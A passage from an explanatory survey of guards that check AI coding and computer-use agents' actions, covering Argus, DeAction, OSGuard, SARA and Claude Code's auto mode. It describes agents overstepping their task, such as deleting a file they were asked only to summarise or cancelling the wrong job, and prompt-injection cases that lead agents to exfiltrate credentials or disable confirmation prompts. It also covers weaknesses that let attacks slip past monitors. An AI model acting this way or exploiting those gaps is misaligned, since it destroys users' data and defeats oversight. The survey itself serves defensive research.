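4. To release the call, Argus adds a permission to the table and wakes the process. The kernel restarts the call, the hook runs again, and this time it finds the permission.
5. To refuse the call, Argus kills the process and any processes it started. The agent's main process survives, learns that the command failed, and can try another approach.

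The error code in the second step prevents the late stops that a plain stop signal allows, so a held call either passes the hook later or never runs. But as with AgentSentinel, earlier calls by the same command may already have taken effect.

If no verdict arrives within a fixed time, Argus kills the waiting process. If the auditor crashes, held processes stay stopped. When the event queue is full, the hook cannot record new operations, so it denies any that it should hold. After ten interventions in one session, Argus terminates the agent, which limits how often an injected instruction can be retried. Argus therefore fails closed, but a slow or broken auditor can stop harmless work.

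### The gap between check and use

Holding an operation also gives its target time to change while the guard waits for a verdict. For example, a file path that the guard has checked may lead to a different file by the time the kernel uses it. The text of the path also sits in the program's own memory, where another part of the program can alter it. The guard may then approve one operation while the kernel carries out another. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. A survey of research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found that only 2 of 39 papers deal mainly with it.

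Argus closes the gap by checking the kernel's own copy of the target. By the time the security hook runs, the kernel has already copied the network address into its own memory, or followed the file path to an *inode*, its internal record of the file. The process cannot change that copy, and the kernel then acts on the same copy that Argus checked. Argus also lists permitted files by inode rather than by name, so renaming a file or giving it a second name does not change which permissions apply.

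The restart after approval needs the same protection, because the kernel reads the call's arguments again. The hook provides this by running a second time and checking the new copy. If the target has changed, no permission should match it.

A guard that receives a system call through seccomp gets it before the kernel has copied any path argument from the program's memory. The guard has to read the path from that memory itself, and the path could change between the check and the kernel's copy, so the guard needs further precautions. *Sandlock* takes the strict view that a sandbox should deny any operation it cannot check without such a race.

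For network connections, Gopalakrishna ties each approval to a single socket, the kernel's object for one connection. The signed verdict identifies that socket, the destination and the first bytes sent, and expires after one use. A general approval to contact a host would also cover a later connection to that host for a different purpose.

Reusing a remembered verdict widens the gap between check and use, since a file that was harmless when the guard approved it may have changed by the next use. NVIDIA advises against ever storing a user's approval of a risky action. Guards that audit thousands of operations can hardly avoid some reuse, and it did little damage in Joos and Pradel's tests, where 36 of 340 attacks got past the guard and remembered approvals explain 2 of those 36. As a compromise, Argus remembers its language model's verdict for the session but gives the kernel a single-use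 permission for each approved operation. A mistaken approval can therefore recur for the same operation, but it never becomes a standing exemption in the kernel.

### Approval prompts

The same gap appears when a person approves the action. An agent's *runtime*, the software that runs its loop, may pause before a risky tool call, store the call and ask the user to approve it. If something changes the stored call before the runtime resumes, the runtime carries out an action the user did not approve.

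In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested whether nine runtimes execute exactly what the user approved. They replaced the language model with a fixed stand-in so that the results would depend only on the runtime. One runtime has no approval step. Of the other eight, three executed only the approved call. One resisted changes made through its normal interface for resuming a paused run, but not changes made to its stored session. The remaining four could execute something other than what the user had approved, though the problem was minor in one. In five of the runtimes, a single approval could take effect twice under some conditions.

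Kodathala and colleagues show that a pause for approval gives much weaker protection than it seems to unless the runtime first locks the call against changes. Their results concern the approval features as the makers document them, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. They did not test Claude Code, Codex or the code editor Cursor, so the findings don't carry over to those products.

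The OpenAI Agents SDK, one of the three that passed, ties each approval to one exact set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ. Kodathala and colleagues' own design goes further. A gateway outside the agent's reach stores the call, shows it to the user and executes the stored copy. If the agent later submits different arguments, nothing runs. As with the kernel's copy in Argus, the agent cannot change the gateway's copy between the check and the use.

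The approver also needs to see the call itself. Many approval prompts show the agent's description of the call, which can leave out the harmful part. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers to compare such descriptions with a display that the gateway generated from the stored call. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the gateway's display. With the gateway's display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. The experiment included no human approvers, and people who see many such prompts may well read them less carefully.

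## How can a guard judge a click or a keystroke?

A shell command at least names a program and its arguments. When an agent works through the screen, its tool call may contain only "left click at (812, 440)". On an email page, that click might archive a message or delete it. Keystrokes are nearly as ambiguous, since pressing Enter can send a message, run a command or start a new line.

To judge a click or keystroke, a guard has to find out what is under the pointer or what the action will cause. It can record which processes start after the click, examine a screenshot taken before it, or try to predict the result. Some guards also use the *accessibility tree*, a description of the interface made for screen readers, which lists buttons and text fields with their labels.

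### Evidence from the operating system

In effect, AgentSentinel lets a click through and judges the first sensitive operation that follows. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent that has to view a web page takes a screenshot and clicks the browser's icon. AgentSentinel's tracer then records that a browser is starting, which fits the task. If the click had started an unfamiliar program instead, the guard could have held that program as it launched.

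This works only if the guard can connect the new process to the agent. On an ordinary desktop, clicking an icon makes the desktop software start the program, so the program does not descend from the agent's main process. A guard that follows only the agent's process tree would miss the program unless the desktop software also runs inside that tree.

In another task, the agent had to change the owner of a directory. It opened a terminal and typed the `chown` command in two steps. AgentSentinel flagged the first step because the text so far named a different directory from the one in the task. A half-typed path can easily name the wrong directory. For example, if the task concerns `/srv/app/logs` and the agent has typed only `/srv/app`, the command seems to cover the whole application. The first step was harmless because a shell doesn't run a command until someone presses Enter.

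Hu and colleagues suggest showing the auditor the agent's next actions, which its scheduler holds. That would help when the model has written two typing steps in one reply. If the model looks at the new screen before deciding what to type next, there is no next action to show. A guard could instead collect the text and audit it when the agent presses Enter, but some programs, such as an editor that saves as the user types, act on every keystroke.

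The operating system provides the least evidence when the agent acts inside a web page that is already open. The browser is running and may already have an encrypted connection to the site, so a click on "Delete account" may not need to start a process or open a new connection. The kernel passes along more encrypted data, as it would after a click on "Next page", so AgentSentinel could have no event to audit.

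Kashyap and colleagues built Argus for agents that work through commands, files and the network. They acknowledge that tracing system calls does not by itself directly reveal what browser agents do, and they leave the search for better observation points to future work. A proxy that decrypts web traffic, like AgentBouncer's, could recover the request behind a click, but its auditor would then have to interpret each site's request format.

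*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses evidence from both the system and the screen to protect agents on Android phones. A rule-based checker compares a fingerprint of the system's file metadata before and after each step, and searches the text on the screen for items such as passwords and card numbers. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, separately judges the screenshot and the action. In the standard setting, a step counts as unsafe if either component flags it. The file comparison can reveal changes that never appear on the screen, but only after they have happened, so that part of the system is a monitor.

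### Judging the action from the screen

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones et al., 2026) presents DeAction, a guard that needs only the user's instruction, the screen and the agent's actions. It accepts an action as *aligned* if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An action can be aligned even if it is clumsy or fails.

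DeAction intercepts each proposed action before it runs and checks it as follows:

1. A language model makes a fast check, giving only a one-sentence reason. If the action is clearly a normal step in the task, such as opening the mail program in order to send an email, it goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the model analyses the action at more length. It looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the click or keystroke means on this screen, predicts the consequences, and compares them with the user's goal.
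3. If the model finds the action misaligned, DeAction returns the analysis to the agent, which proposes another action. In the live tests, the agent could make up to three such corrections.

The second stage also needs a record of what the agent has done so far. Sending every earlier screenshot would be slow, so after each action a model writes a short summary of what changed. A summary takes about 41 tokens (the small units of text a model reads), compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot. In a test on part of their benchmark, Ning and colleagues found that summaries gave better detection than screenshots and cut the check from 18 seconds to 11. DeAction writes the summaries while the agent continues to work, so writing them adds no delay.

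The benchmark contains 2,264 actions labelled by people, 1,000 of them misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as its model, DeAction caught 77% of the misaligned actions and wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned ones, so 90% of its flags were correct. With the faster GPT-5.1 Instant, it caught 86% of the misaligned actions but wrongly flagged about 25% of the aligned ones.

Ning and colleagues used the Instant version in live tests, where it did better than one might expect from those figures. On tasks with planted instructions, it cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. On ordinary desktop tasks, Claude's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while the other two agents did slightly better with the guard. An attack often takes several steps, so DeAction has several chances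 to stop it, and a wrong flag need not end the task because the agent can try again. DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and in 78% of those cases the agent's revisions led to an aligned action.

On average, the check took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step, which would add over two minutes to a 20-step task. The fast check cleared 45% of actions by itself, in an average of 3.2 seconds.

Ning and colleagues found that DeAction sometimes misread what was at a given pair of coordinates or took too narrow a view of what the task required. Well-disguised planted instructions could also fool it. Claude Code's auto mode withholds such text from its guard model, but a guard for clicks can hardly do the same, because it needs to see the screen to know what the coordinates refer to.

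*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard that separately classifies a small image cropped around the click target and the agent's stated reason for the click. Using less of the screen gives planted text less chance to influence the verdict, but an image of a "Confirm" button may not show what the button confirms.

### OSGuard: harmless requests, harmful steps

Ning and colleagues found that DeAction most easily detected actions prompted by planted instructions, because the instructions leave visible clues. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards on full tasks without an attacker, where the user makes a harmless request but the agent may do damage in carrying it out.

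The first part of the benchmark has 324 single actions. For each one, the guard receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action, and must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. An unsafe action would cause a significant side effect beyond what the task requires, such as changing the wrong file. People assigned the correct labels using the same information.

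Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled 79.9% of the actions correctly, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. DeAction, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled 58% correctly, although the same combination had scored 84% on DeAction's own benchmark. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that DeAction transfers poorly to the unsafe actions in their data, since it labelled only 21% of them as unsafe.

That comparison is probably too harsh on DeAction. DeAction's own benchmark tests only whether a guard can tell if an action is aligned, while OSGuard also requires it to identify the kind of problem. In practice, a guard blocks both unrelated and unsafe actions, so confusing the two does no harm. The published scores imply that DeAction labelled most of the remaining unsafe actions as unrelated, and would have allowed about 22% of all the actions it should have blocked. With the same model, it missed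 26% on its own benchmark. On OSGuard, Gemini would have allowed about 10% by the same calculation.

Actions by agents working on tasks with a hidden hazard were much harder to judge, and no guard labelled more than 57% of them correctly.

The second part of OSGuard uses 45 complete tasks of this sort. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan started from desktop tasks that the agent could already complete. They left the instructions unchanged but added something to the computer that the agent ought to preserve. For example, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browsing history, which now also contains entries from other sites. Deleting the entire history would fulfil the request but destroy the other entries. At the end, a program checks whether the agent completed the task and left the protected items intact.

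Without a guard, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all 45 tasks but did damage in 17 of them (37.8%). With Gemini as the guard, it did damage in 15 (33.3%). The guard corrected one harmful run and halted another, but it also halted one run that had been safe, so the number of safe completions stayed at 28. With so few runs affected, this small benefit could be due to chance.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a guard to recognise. This is plausible because both models work from much the same view of the screen. In the history task, for example, the entries worth keeping might be further down the list, where neither model can see them. The guards all ran on models from late 2025. Current models would probably do better, but even a stronger model could not assess information missing from its input.

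### Letting the application predict the result

Predicting what an action will do can be as hard as choosing the action, as Lee, Im and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*. Checking the screen afterwards is easier, but by then the agent may have made an irreversible payment. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o review actions in advance on long, complicated phone tasks, it wrongly flagged 60% of the correct runs.

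The guard VeriSafe Agent relies on the application to predict what a tap will do. The app's developer adds a few lines of code around the part of the program that responds to a tap, so that the app first reports the state the tap would produce. Suppose a user wants to reserve a table at restaurant R before 7 pm. At the start of the task, a language model translates the request into logical conditions on the restaurant, date and time. When the agent taps "Reserve", the app reports the details of the booking it is about to make. If the restaurant is S, one of the conditions is false, and the guard blocks the tap before it reaches the code that makes the booking.

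After the initial translation, the checks use only logic, so the computation they need hardly grows with the length of the task. Developers can also choose which actions to check. For example, they might check a delivery address only when it is submitted, rather than as each field is filled in, which would avoid the sort of error AgentSentinel made with the half-typed command.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions in 18 apps, half of them paired with actions that did not match. It gave the right verdict in 94.3% to 98.3% of cases, depending on whether it could reuse conditions from earlier tasks. At its best, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct runs and missed 0.7% of the wrong ones.

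These were commercial apps whose source code was unavailable, so Lee and colleagues added the state descriptions by hand. The results show how well the logic works with good descriptions, but not whether developers would write them. VeriSafe Agent also relies on the agent it checks to mark which actions are critical. It blocks a critical action that breaks the conditions, but if any other action breaks them, it only issues a warning, which the agent can override by repeating the action. This makes it better suited to catching honest mistakes than to stopping an agent that an injection has taken over.

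### If the screen changes before the click

When a guard checks a click against a screenshot, the screen can change before the click lands. System calls have the same gap between check and use, but here it can last for seconds. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average of 6.5 seconds, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2. A check as slow as DeAction's would roughly double the average. During the delay, a dialog box might open under the pointer, or a malicious program might put a different button there.

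Xu's remedy compares the screen with the earlier screenshot just before the click, looking at the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows. This takes less than 0.1 seconds. It stopped all 180 test attacks that changed the visible screen or its windows, with no false alarms. It stopped almost none of the attacks that altered a web page without changing its appearance.

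A guard inside the browser can detect more of these changes. The one in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) monitors the page's underlying structure as well as its layout. If something relevant has changed, it pauses the agent and notifies the user. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) instead leaves recovery to the agent. Its guard compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot and rejects the click if they differ, so the model can choose a new action.

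Rechecking shortens the gap but does not close it, because the screen can still change between the recheck and the click. VeriSafe Agent can shorten it further, since the app intercepts the tap itself and can report the values its booking code will use.

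## How does a guard tell whether an operation belongs to the task?

A user describes a task in ordinary language, but the guard has to judge events such as "process 4156 is trying to connect to this address". *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The agent may then read source files, start a compiler and run tests, none of which the request mentions. A guard has to establish both that the agent caused an operation and that the user's request justifies it. AgentSight mostly addresses the first.

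### Tracing an operation back to the model's reply

AgentSight, which shares several developers with ActPlane, observes agents but does not block anything. It copies the agent's traffic with its language model at the points where the text is not encrypted, and it records process, file and network events in the kernel. It then uses three signals to join the two records:

- *Process ancestry.* AgentSight follows every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, so it can attribute a compiler's file accesses to the agent.
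- *Closeness in time.* It links an operation to a model reply that came just before it, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Matching arguments.* It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply among the arguments of later system calls.

Each signal can work where another fails. A long build may open files minutes after the reply that started it, but ancestry still connects those files to the agent. A matching file name often shows which of several replies led to an operation, which ancestry can't do.

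A second language model then reviews the joined record and returns an explanation with a confidence score. In one test, an agent had to download and build a C project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent obeyed the instruction and sent `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The file had already been sent by the time the model reached this conclusion, and the result comes from a single demonstration.

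None of the three signals shows that an operation is legitimate, though. After a successful injection, the model itself writes the upload command, which runs promptly in a child process and uses an address that exactly matches the model's reply. Kashyap and colleagues point out that a model repeats targets from planted text in its later output, so if a guard took its permissions from the conversation, injected text could supply the permission for the action it requested. Argus therefore takes permissions only from the user's own words and the administrator's settings.

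### What Argus accepts as the task

Argus also copies the requests the agent sends to its model before they are encrypted. Some entries in these requests are labelled as the user's, but the label is unreliable because the agent's software may also apply it to tool results. Argus accepts an entry only if it matches text that reached the agent through one of the user's input channels. These are the command line that started the agent, its terminal or standard input, and any local connection the administrator has set up for the user interface. The accepted text becomes the *declared intent*, and anything the user types later extends it.

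This check establishes how the text arrived, but not who wrote it. A user who pastes an error log or a web page into the terminal gives any instruction in it the user's authority. One part of Kashyap and colleagues' benchmark puts the malicious instruction directly in the task. With GPT-5.1 as the agent's model, 14 of 15 such attacks succeeded in at least one of five runs despite Argus. The other three models mostly refused these instructions even without a guard. Argus's threat model excludes direct injection by the user, but users paste text often enough that the gap probably matters.

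### From the user's words to rights

A language model next turns the declared intent into a list of rights. Its only input is the text that Argus has accepted, so content the agent retrieves cannot influence it. It lists every file, directory and host that the text names, and gives each one rights as follows:

- *Read* goes to every named file.
- *Modify* requires a request to create, edit or write the file.
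- *Delete* requires a request to remove, move, rename or replace it.
- *Send* goes to any host that the user asks the agent to contact.

For each right to modify or delete, the model must quote the exact words that request it. Ordinary code then discards any target that does not appear word for word in the user's text, and any right to modify or delete whose quotation does not appear there.

The model therefore cannot invent a file, but it can still misread a sentence. If the user writes "do not edit config.yaml", the quotation check would accept the words "edit config.yaml" as support for a right to modify the file, because they appear in the text. The only protection is an instruction to the model not to add rights that the task forbids. The right to send is also broad. Fetching a page counts as contacting its host, so a request to read one page of a forum also allows the agent to post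 there.

A request doesn't mention most of the resources an agent needs. Fixing a failing test, for example, can involve hundreds of source files and a package registry. Argus therefore lets the agent read and modify everything in its working directory, but delete only the files it created during the session. The administrator can add trusted hosts, such as the Python registry pypi.org, and scratch directories, such as `/tmp`. Some other guards instead have a person authorise the agent's rights for each task.

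### The three layers

Argus stores these rights in tables inside the kernel, where a quick lookup settles most permitted operations. If the lookup fails, a program outside the kernel judges the operation in up to three layers:

1. *Names.* The program compares the file path, exactly as the process gave it, with the names in the list. A bare name such as `report.txt` matches only a file under the working directory.
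2. *Resolved paths.* It works out which file the path really leads to, following links and relative directories, and looks for that file in the list. This lets `../docs/report.txt` match a file that the user gave by its full path.
3. *The auditor.* A separate language model judges whatever the first two layers have not authorised, if its verdict would make a difference.

A match in either of the first two layers authorises the operation only if the list also grants the right that the operation needs. For a connection, Argus first checks whether the address belongs to a permitted host whose name the agent has just looked up. The first two layers accept places that hold credentials, such as `~/.ssh` and `.env` files, only if the user gave the exact path.

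The auditor returns a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, a reason, and the parts of the record that decided the verdict. Argus releases the operation only if the auditor finds it consistent with the task and gives a confidence of at least 0.7, so an approval with lower confidence counts as a refusal. The confidence is the model's own estimate, and a score of 0.7 may not mean it is right 70% of the time. Kashyap and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the auditor in all their tests.

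Argus never holds reads or new processes. Its auditor later reviews those involving places that store credentials, and Argus only logs the rest.

### Asked to summarise, the agent deletes

Kashyap and colleagues work through a case in which the user's request is "Summarize ~/docs/report.txt". The agent, which is working in a different directory, runs `rm ~/docs/report.txt`, a command that deletes the file. The user named the file but asked only for a summary, so the list contains a right to read it and no right to delete it. The kernel lookup therefore fails. The path then matches the list, but the match does not supply the missing right, so Argus holds the deletion and sends the auditor this record:

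| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| User's request | Summarize ~/docs/report.txt |
| Rights | Read on that file; no hosts |
| Working directory | /home/u/proj |
| Operation | Delete /home/u/docs/report.txt, attempted by process 4121 |
| Process chain | `rm`, started by the shell bash, started by the agent's Python program |
| Sensitive files read, unmatched connections, earlier violations | None |

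The auditor is instructed to check whether the task requires this right on this file, whether the process chain shows the operation arising from the task, and whether the operation could expose or destroy sensitive data. Suppose the task is to summarise a report and the agent tries to delete a file. Summarising only requires reading the report. The process chain shows that the deletion came from the agent, but does not connect it to summarising. The process has not touched any credentials, but that does not justify deleting the file.

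In the published example, the auditor classifies the deletion as inconsistent with the task, with a confidence of 0.95. Its stated reason is that the task grants only read access and a summary does not require deletion. Argus then kills the `rm` process, and the agent can continue with the summary.

A guard that checked only whether the user had mentioned the file would have allowed the deletion. But Argus does not hold writes in the working directory, so it would not have stopped the agent from emptying the report if the file had been there.

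### Following sensitive data from process to process

An agent can leak a secret in steps that each look harmless. It might read a credential, pack it into an archive, and upload the archive to a trusted host. Argus connects these steps with *taint tracking*. As with ActPlane's labels, a process that reads a sensitive file gets a mark, and the mark spreads to the files the process writes and the processes it starts.

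The mark also passes through pipes (which feed one program's output into another) and to any process that later reads a marked file. It lasts for the whole session. A marked process can send data without an audit only to hosts that the user named. To send data to hosts on the administrator's list, it now needs the auditor's approval, and the record shows which sensitive files the data may have come from.

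Kashyap and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test. A planted instruction leads the agent to read an Amazon cloud credential with `cat` and pipe it to the upload program `curl`. Argus marks `cat`, and the mark passes through the pipe to `curl`. When `curl` tries to connect to an outside host, Argus holds the connection. The user named neither the host nor the credential, so the auditor rejects the upload and Argus kills `curl`.

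The tracking is coarse. Tool results return to the agent through a pipe, so after a command reads a secret, the agent's main process is marked too, along with every command it runs from then on. This is a sensible precaution, because the model could copy the secret into a new command without the kernel recording it. But after one legitimate read of a .env file, every new connection to the package registry may need an audit, which adds delay and risks a false block.

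### What the auditor may read

AgentSentinel, Argus and Claude Code's auto mode all use a language model to compare operations with the task, but they give it different material:

| Guard | Source of the task | Other evidence | What the auditor lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | A running summary of the conversation, including tool results | The held operation and its process chain | A reliable way to tell the user's words from planted text |
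| Argus | Text from the user's own input channels | The rights, the operation, its process chain and any sensitive files read | The agent's other tool calls and all tool results |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages | The agent's tool calls | Tool results, the agent's explanations and system calls |

AgentSentinel's summary can provide useful context, such as that the agent had to search for a file to do its task. But an attacker can also influence the summary. When Hu and colleagues added malicious instructions to the task text, the summariser produced a false summary on GPT-4o, though not on the other three models they tried.

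In Argus, text planted in retrieved content cannot change the request or the rights, but it can still reach the auditor inside a file name or a command's arguments. Argus cuts each piece of text to 512 bytes, encodes it as data, and tells the auditor to treat any instruction in the record as evidence of an injection. Even with these measures, Kashyap and colleagues don't assume the auditor's verdicts are correct.

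The drawback is that Argus's auditor does not have the material the agent is working from. Suppose a user asks an agent to follow a setup guide, and the guide gives the address of a download site. The auditor receives the address but not the guide. Its instructions let it accept a target the task doesn't name if the task cannot be completed without that target, but without the guide it has to guess whether this is the case. When the agent ran on GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alert in every harmless run of the benchmark's web tasks. Kashyap and colleagues link these alerts to destinations the agent learned during the task. The other three models triggered no such alerts, so how an agent goes about a task seems to matter too.

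Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls but not their results. It can therefore detect, for instance, that the agent is about to run a script it wrote a few steps before. But Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

Auto mode handles this uncertainty by treating whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block the deletion because the job could belong to someone else. It would presumably do so even if the agent had picked the right job.

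When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and gave the agent's own account more influence over the verdict.

### Targets the agent learns during the task

Older tests may hide how often this problem arises. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built 60 tasks that all require this. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. Almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. They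 did not test Argus or auto mode, which came later.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a way to accept such targets without accepting every instruction that comes with them. Suppose a user asks an agent to "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice". The agent has to search to learn the file's identifier, and the search result may also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker. The identifier only specifies which file the user has already permitted the agent to send, but sending it to the extra recipient would go beyond that permission.

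The paper's guard, SARA, checks tool calls. It first works out from the user's request which effects, objects and recipients the user permits. A language model that does not have the user's task then examines each tool result and records any action requested in the text, including the exact values proposed for it. For example, it records an email address if the text asks for the report to be forwarded there, but not if the address is given as contact information. SARA also keeps a history of the allowed calls that succeeded.

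Once any tool result has contained an instruction to act, every later call with outside effects must fit the user's goal and follow from earlier authorised calls. Each of its arguments must also be supported. An authorised search returned the report's identifier, so that argument is supported. The attacker's address is unsupported because the user never gave it and it first appeared as part of a proposed action. It remains unsupported even if a later result contains it again.

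The history mattered more for usefulness than for security. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, attacks succeeded less than 0.2% of the time on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and removing the history hardly changed that. But removing it cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 63% to 53% on AgentDojo and from 55% to 42% on AgentDyn.

SARA fully reviews a call only after its model has detected a tool result that urges an action, so an attacker who got past that model would avoid the full review. The tests used four fixed styles of attack, so they don't show how hard it would be to get past the model. SARA's method would also be difficult to add to Argus, because a system call has no argument that names a recipient. Linking an address to the search that returned it would also require the tool results that Argus withholds from its auditor.

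Sometimes the user explicitly refers the agent to a file for the details. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits what such a file can authorise. If the user says "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply only the payee and the amount. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may also supply the steps. If the manual refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may use the spreadsheet as data but may not take new steps from it. AgentTracer reconstructs attacks after the fact, but a live guard could use the same rule.

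### Harm through permitted operations

An attacker who can edit `bill.txt` can still choose the payee. The user authorised a payment to whoever the bill names, so comparing the payment with the request reveals nothing wrong. Kashyap and colleagues exclude all such cases from Argus's guarantees, for example when an agent writes incorrect content into a file the user asked it to edit. The backdoor inserted during a bug fix in Dziemian and colleagues' competition is another such case.

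More precise permissions would reduce the problem somewhat. Yao and colleagues discuss a request to summarise a payroll file and send only the summary to an outside auditor. Their system checks the action, the target and any conditions separately, so it can flag an agent that sends the whole file to the correct address. Argus's four rights cannot express such a condition. Once the user has named a host, even a process that carries the mark for sensitive data can send it anything.

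In other cases, a permitted operation sets up a later one that the guard can stop. Kashyap and colleagues describe a flaw in the coding agent GitHub Copilot, in which planted text made the agent edit a settings file so that commands no longer needed the user's confirmation. The agent then ran the attacker's command. Argus would presumably allow the edit if the file was in the working directory. But its checks do not depend on Copilot's settings, so it would still hold the connection if the command tried to send data to an unapproved host. With a backdoor in a requested bug fix, there may be no such later operation during the session, in which case the only way to find the harm is to examine the code.

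## How do Claude Code and Codex check actions, and do they do better than the user?

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, at first paused before a risky operation and asked the user to judge whether it belonged to the task. Users nearly always approved. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August.

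Many users also set up their tools to skip permission prompts. By June, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizeable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python", which is close to allowing everything.

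Both companies now let a language model answer the prompts instead of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, though its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs still started in manual mode. Codex has had a similar feature, Auto-review, since April, but in May OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer, so developers had to switch Auto-review on.

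### Three tiers in auto mode

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers, and only the third involves a language model:

1. *Safe tools and the user's own rules.* File reads, searches and other calls that cannot change anything run at once. So do calls that match a rule the user has written to allow them.
2. *Edits inside the project.* The agent can write files in the project directory without a check, because the user can review the changes through version control.
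3. *Everything else.* Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, file changes elsewhere and new subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work) go to the classifier.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent also needs the classifier's approval to write to certain protected paths, even if a user's rule allows the write.

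Even a narrow pre-approval rule can let many different actions run unchecked. If a user has pre-approved `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, a test that uploads a file runs without any check of the command. Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands helps because it also sends requests for network access to the classifier. Once the classifier approves a host, the approval lasts until new content enters the conversation.

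### How the classifier decides

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that many projects keep for the agent. CLAUDE.md is somewhat weaker evidence of what the user wants than the user's messages, since another contributor may have written it. Anthropic leaves out read-only lookups, tool results and the agent's prose. The agent could use that prose to argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it.

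Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, Anthropic has Claude Code collect some of the missing facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether there is any. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public or private. In other cases the agent has to be more explicit. For example, the classifier refuses `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes whatever directory the variable names, if the value came only from earlier command output. The classifier can judge the deletion if the agent writes out the actual path.

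The classifier has instructions to compare the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for. The March version had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as sending internal data outside, disabling logs and deploying to production, and Anthropic has since added many more. One exception lets the agent install packages the project already declares. Organisations can edit both lists and describe which servers and repositories they trust.

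A user's words can override most block rules, and they can also add restrictions. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. That restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much various defences permit, found that auto mode allowed every call tried when the instruction to make the call was in the user's input. Since August, Anthropic has described one category, sending code or secrets to outside parties, as something the classifier should never approve, even on request.

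This trust causes a problem with subagents. The main agent's instruction looks like a user message to a subagent, so anything the main agent delegates appears to have the user's permission. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still see the real user's messages. It then checks each action the subagent takes, and reviews all of them together when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has made it act against the user.

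The classifier's quick first stage gives only a one-word answer, and any action it flags goes to the slower second stage. When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal and can try something else. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

A separate model scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. An attacker then has to get planted text past this scan, mislead the agent, and get it to make a tool call that looks acceptable to a classifier that has not read that text.

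### Auto mode's error rates

In March, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions:

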